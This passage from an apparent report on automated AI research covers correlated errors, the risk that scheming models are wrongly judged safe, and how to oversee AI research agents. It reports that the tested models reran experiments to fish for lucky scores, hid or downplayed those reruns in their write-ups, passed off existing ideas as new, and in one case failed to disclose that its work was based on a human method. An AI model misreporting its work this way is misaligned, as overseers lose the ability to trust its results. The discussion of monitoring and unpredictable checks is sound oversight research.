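| 300 | 560 right, 440 wrong | 280 right, 440 wrong |
| 400 | 480 right, 520 wrong | 240 right, 520 wrong |

If the referee passes fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when nobody has copied it.

Kuhle's simplest remedy is to let summaries draw on unrefereed preprints, which restores the limit of 37.5 percent. Summaries could also give less weight to papers that copied the AI, but someone would have to identify those papers. Authors can help by doing some independent work. If those who use AI adopt its answer only half the time and otherwise investigate as carefully as everyone else, the summary stays right until they write 75 percent of the papers.

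The thresholds are less exact than they look. If a question has many possible answers, careful authors who err would scatter among the wrong ones, and the correct answer could remain the most common until about 44 percent of papers copied the AI. Kuhle's referee also treats correct and mistaken dissent alike, while a referee that examined the evidence would pass correct dissent more often. But Kuhle assumes that careful authors err independently of one another and of the AI. If they rely on the same data or ask the same model for advice, the summary could fail sooner.

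### AI systems that study AI safety

Correlated errors could do the most harm where AI systems help decide whether their own successors are safe. AI companies hope to automate much of *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Agents would run experiments on the next model, and people would combine the results into an estimate of the risk that the model is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective.

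Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Some of the necessary judgements have no clear standard of success, and people tend to get them wrong. For instance, researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to judge how much a test of its honesty reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. The paper gives four reasons why AI mistakes in such work may escape review more often than human mistakes.

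Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that judges overlook. This matters less for proofs and code that a computer can check, because training can also reward passing those checks. But a computer can't settle questions such as what an honesty test reveals.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A reviewer who knows about this mistake can easily check for it everywhere, so the danger is mistakes that nobody has thought to look for yet.

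Agents may propose solutions that rest on arguments people can't follow. Overseers could refuse to rely on such arguments, but a company that refused would give up any benefit from those solutions and might fall behind one that accepted them.

Finally, agents that share the same training may produce research that is wrong for the same reason. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is safe, and has a one in three chance of doing so if it is scheming. If the tests are independent and all ten results are reassuring, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about one in 59,000. But suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false they will give reassuring results whether or not the model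 is scheming. The probability is then about 9 percent. Somebody who finds the shared mistake can correct all ten papers at once, but has to find it before the company uses the model.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research is full of mistakes too, and that science progresses anyway because later work exposes them. But they point out that a company that wrongly declares a model safe may not get a second attempt. Researchers can practise on weaker models, where failures do less harm, but the methods that work there may fail on stronger ones.

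Two other remedies are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, and to divide hard judgements into easier ones, as in debate. Bowkis and colleagues consider both promising but unfinished. Without a way to grade the hard task, nobody can measure directly whether the skill has carried over. Dividing a judgement helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and somebody still has to work out how the uncertainties in the parts are related.

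### Two tests of AI researchers

Overseers would have to catch weak results like those in recent experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. Adjusted for its slowness, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

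The write-ups made the research look better than that. Both models had repeated training runs with almost no changes, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Both models also presented existing ideas as new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which reduces the value of having an AI do it.

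Kirgis and colleagues found a different failing when they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drawn sweeping negative conclusions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

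As far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell from the records, these agents didn't inflate their results. They started with more impressive claims and dropped them when experiments failed. But honest reporting didn't make up for experiments that couldn't answer the question.

The agents could also ask for AI reviews. In 15 rounds, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing service was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. A producer who pays for review should therefore not choose the reviewer.

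This evidence about AI reviewers is encouraging but limited. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. The results may become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported fast progress in November and said that it was becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which seemed to have learned of the human method in training. Both still fell short of that method, and Astra didn't disclose that it had based its work on it.

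### What people still have to check

People can save the most time by checking early. Both agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. An expert who spent an hour reviewing the plan at that point might have prevented five days of useless experiments, whereas the authors who graded the finished papers needed days. Human judgement also adds most at the planning stage, because the plan determines what evidence would answer the question.

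Overseers also need to compare the write-up with the record of what the agent did. They could have the computer system, rather than the agent, log every training run. A simple program could then detect whether the agent had run the same method ten times and published the best score. People would have to decide which records to demand, but they wouldn't have to read them all.

Somebody also has to measure what share of faults the AI reviewer misses. Suppose officials from several towns fully check 100 randomly chosen reports without looking at the AI's reviews. They find 20 serious faults, eight of which the AI had also found. The AI's detection rate is then about 40 percent, so for every 40 faults it finds in other reports, it misses about 60. Because this estimate rests on only 20 faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. It could be even lower if the officials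 and the AI overlook the same faults, because nobody counts those faults.

The 100 checks would take 400 hours. The officials could save time by planting faults in old reports, as programmers sometimes do to check a program's tests. Planted faults only test whether the AI can find mistakes that people can think of, so the officials would still need some random checks. The towns could add the cost to what they charge consultants. Spread over 8,000 reports, the checks would add $2.50 to the $12 for each report.

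When many results depend on one assumption, checking it can be more useful than reading any of the papers. In the example of the ten papers, an expert could reduce the risk from 9 percent to almost nothing by establishing that the shared assumption was true, but redoing the calculations in all ten would leave it at 9 percent. Under the expected-loss rule, such an assumption therefore gets a long review.

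An overseer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers or assumptions that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this only moves the problem, because the overseer then has to trust the agent's judgement about importance. People could instead choose some checks themselves based on what a fault could damage, pick others at random, and let AI reviewers decide only how to use the remaining review time. An agent that misjudged what mattered, or deliberately hid it, would still face some checks it could neither predict nor influence.
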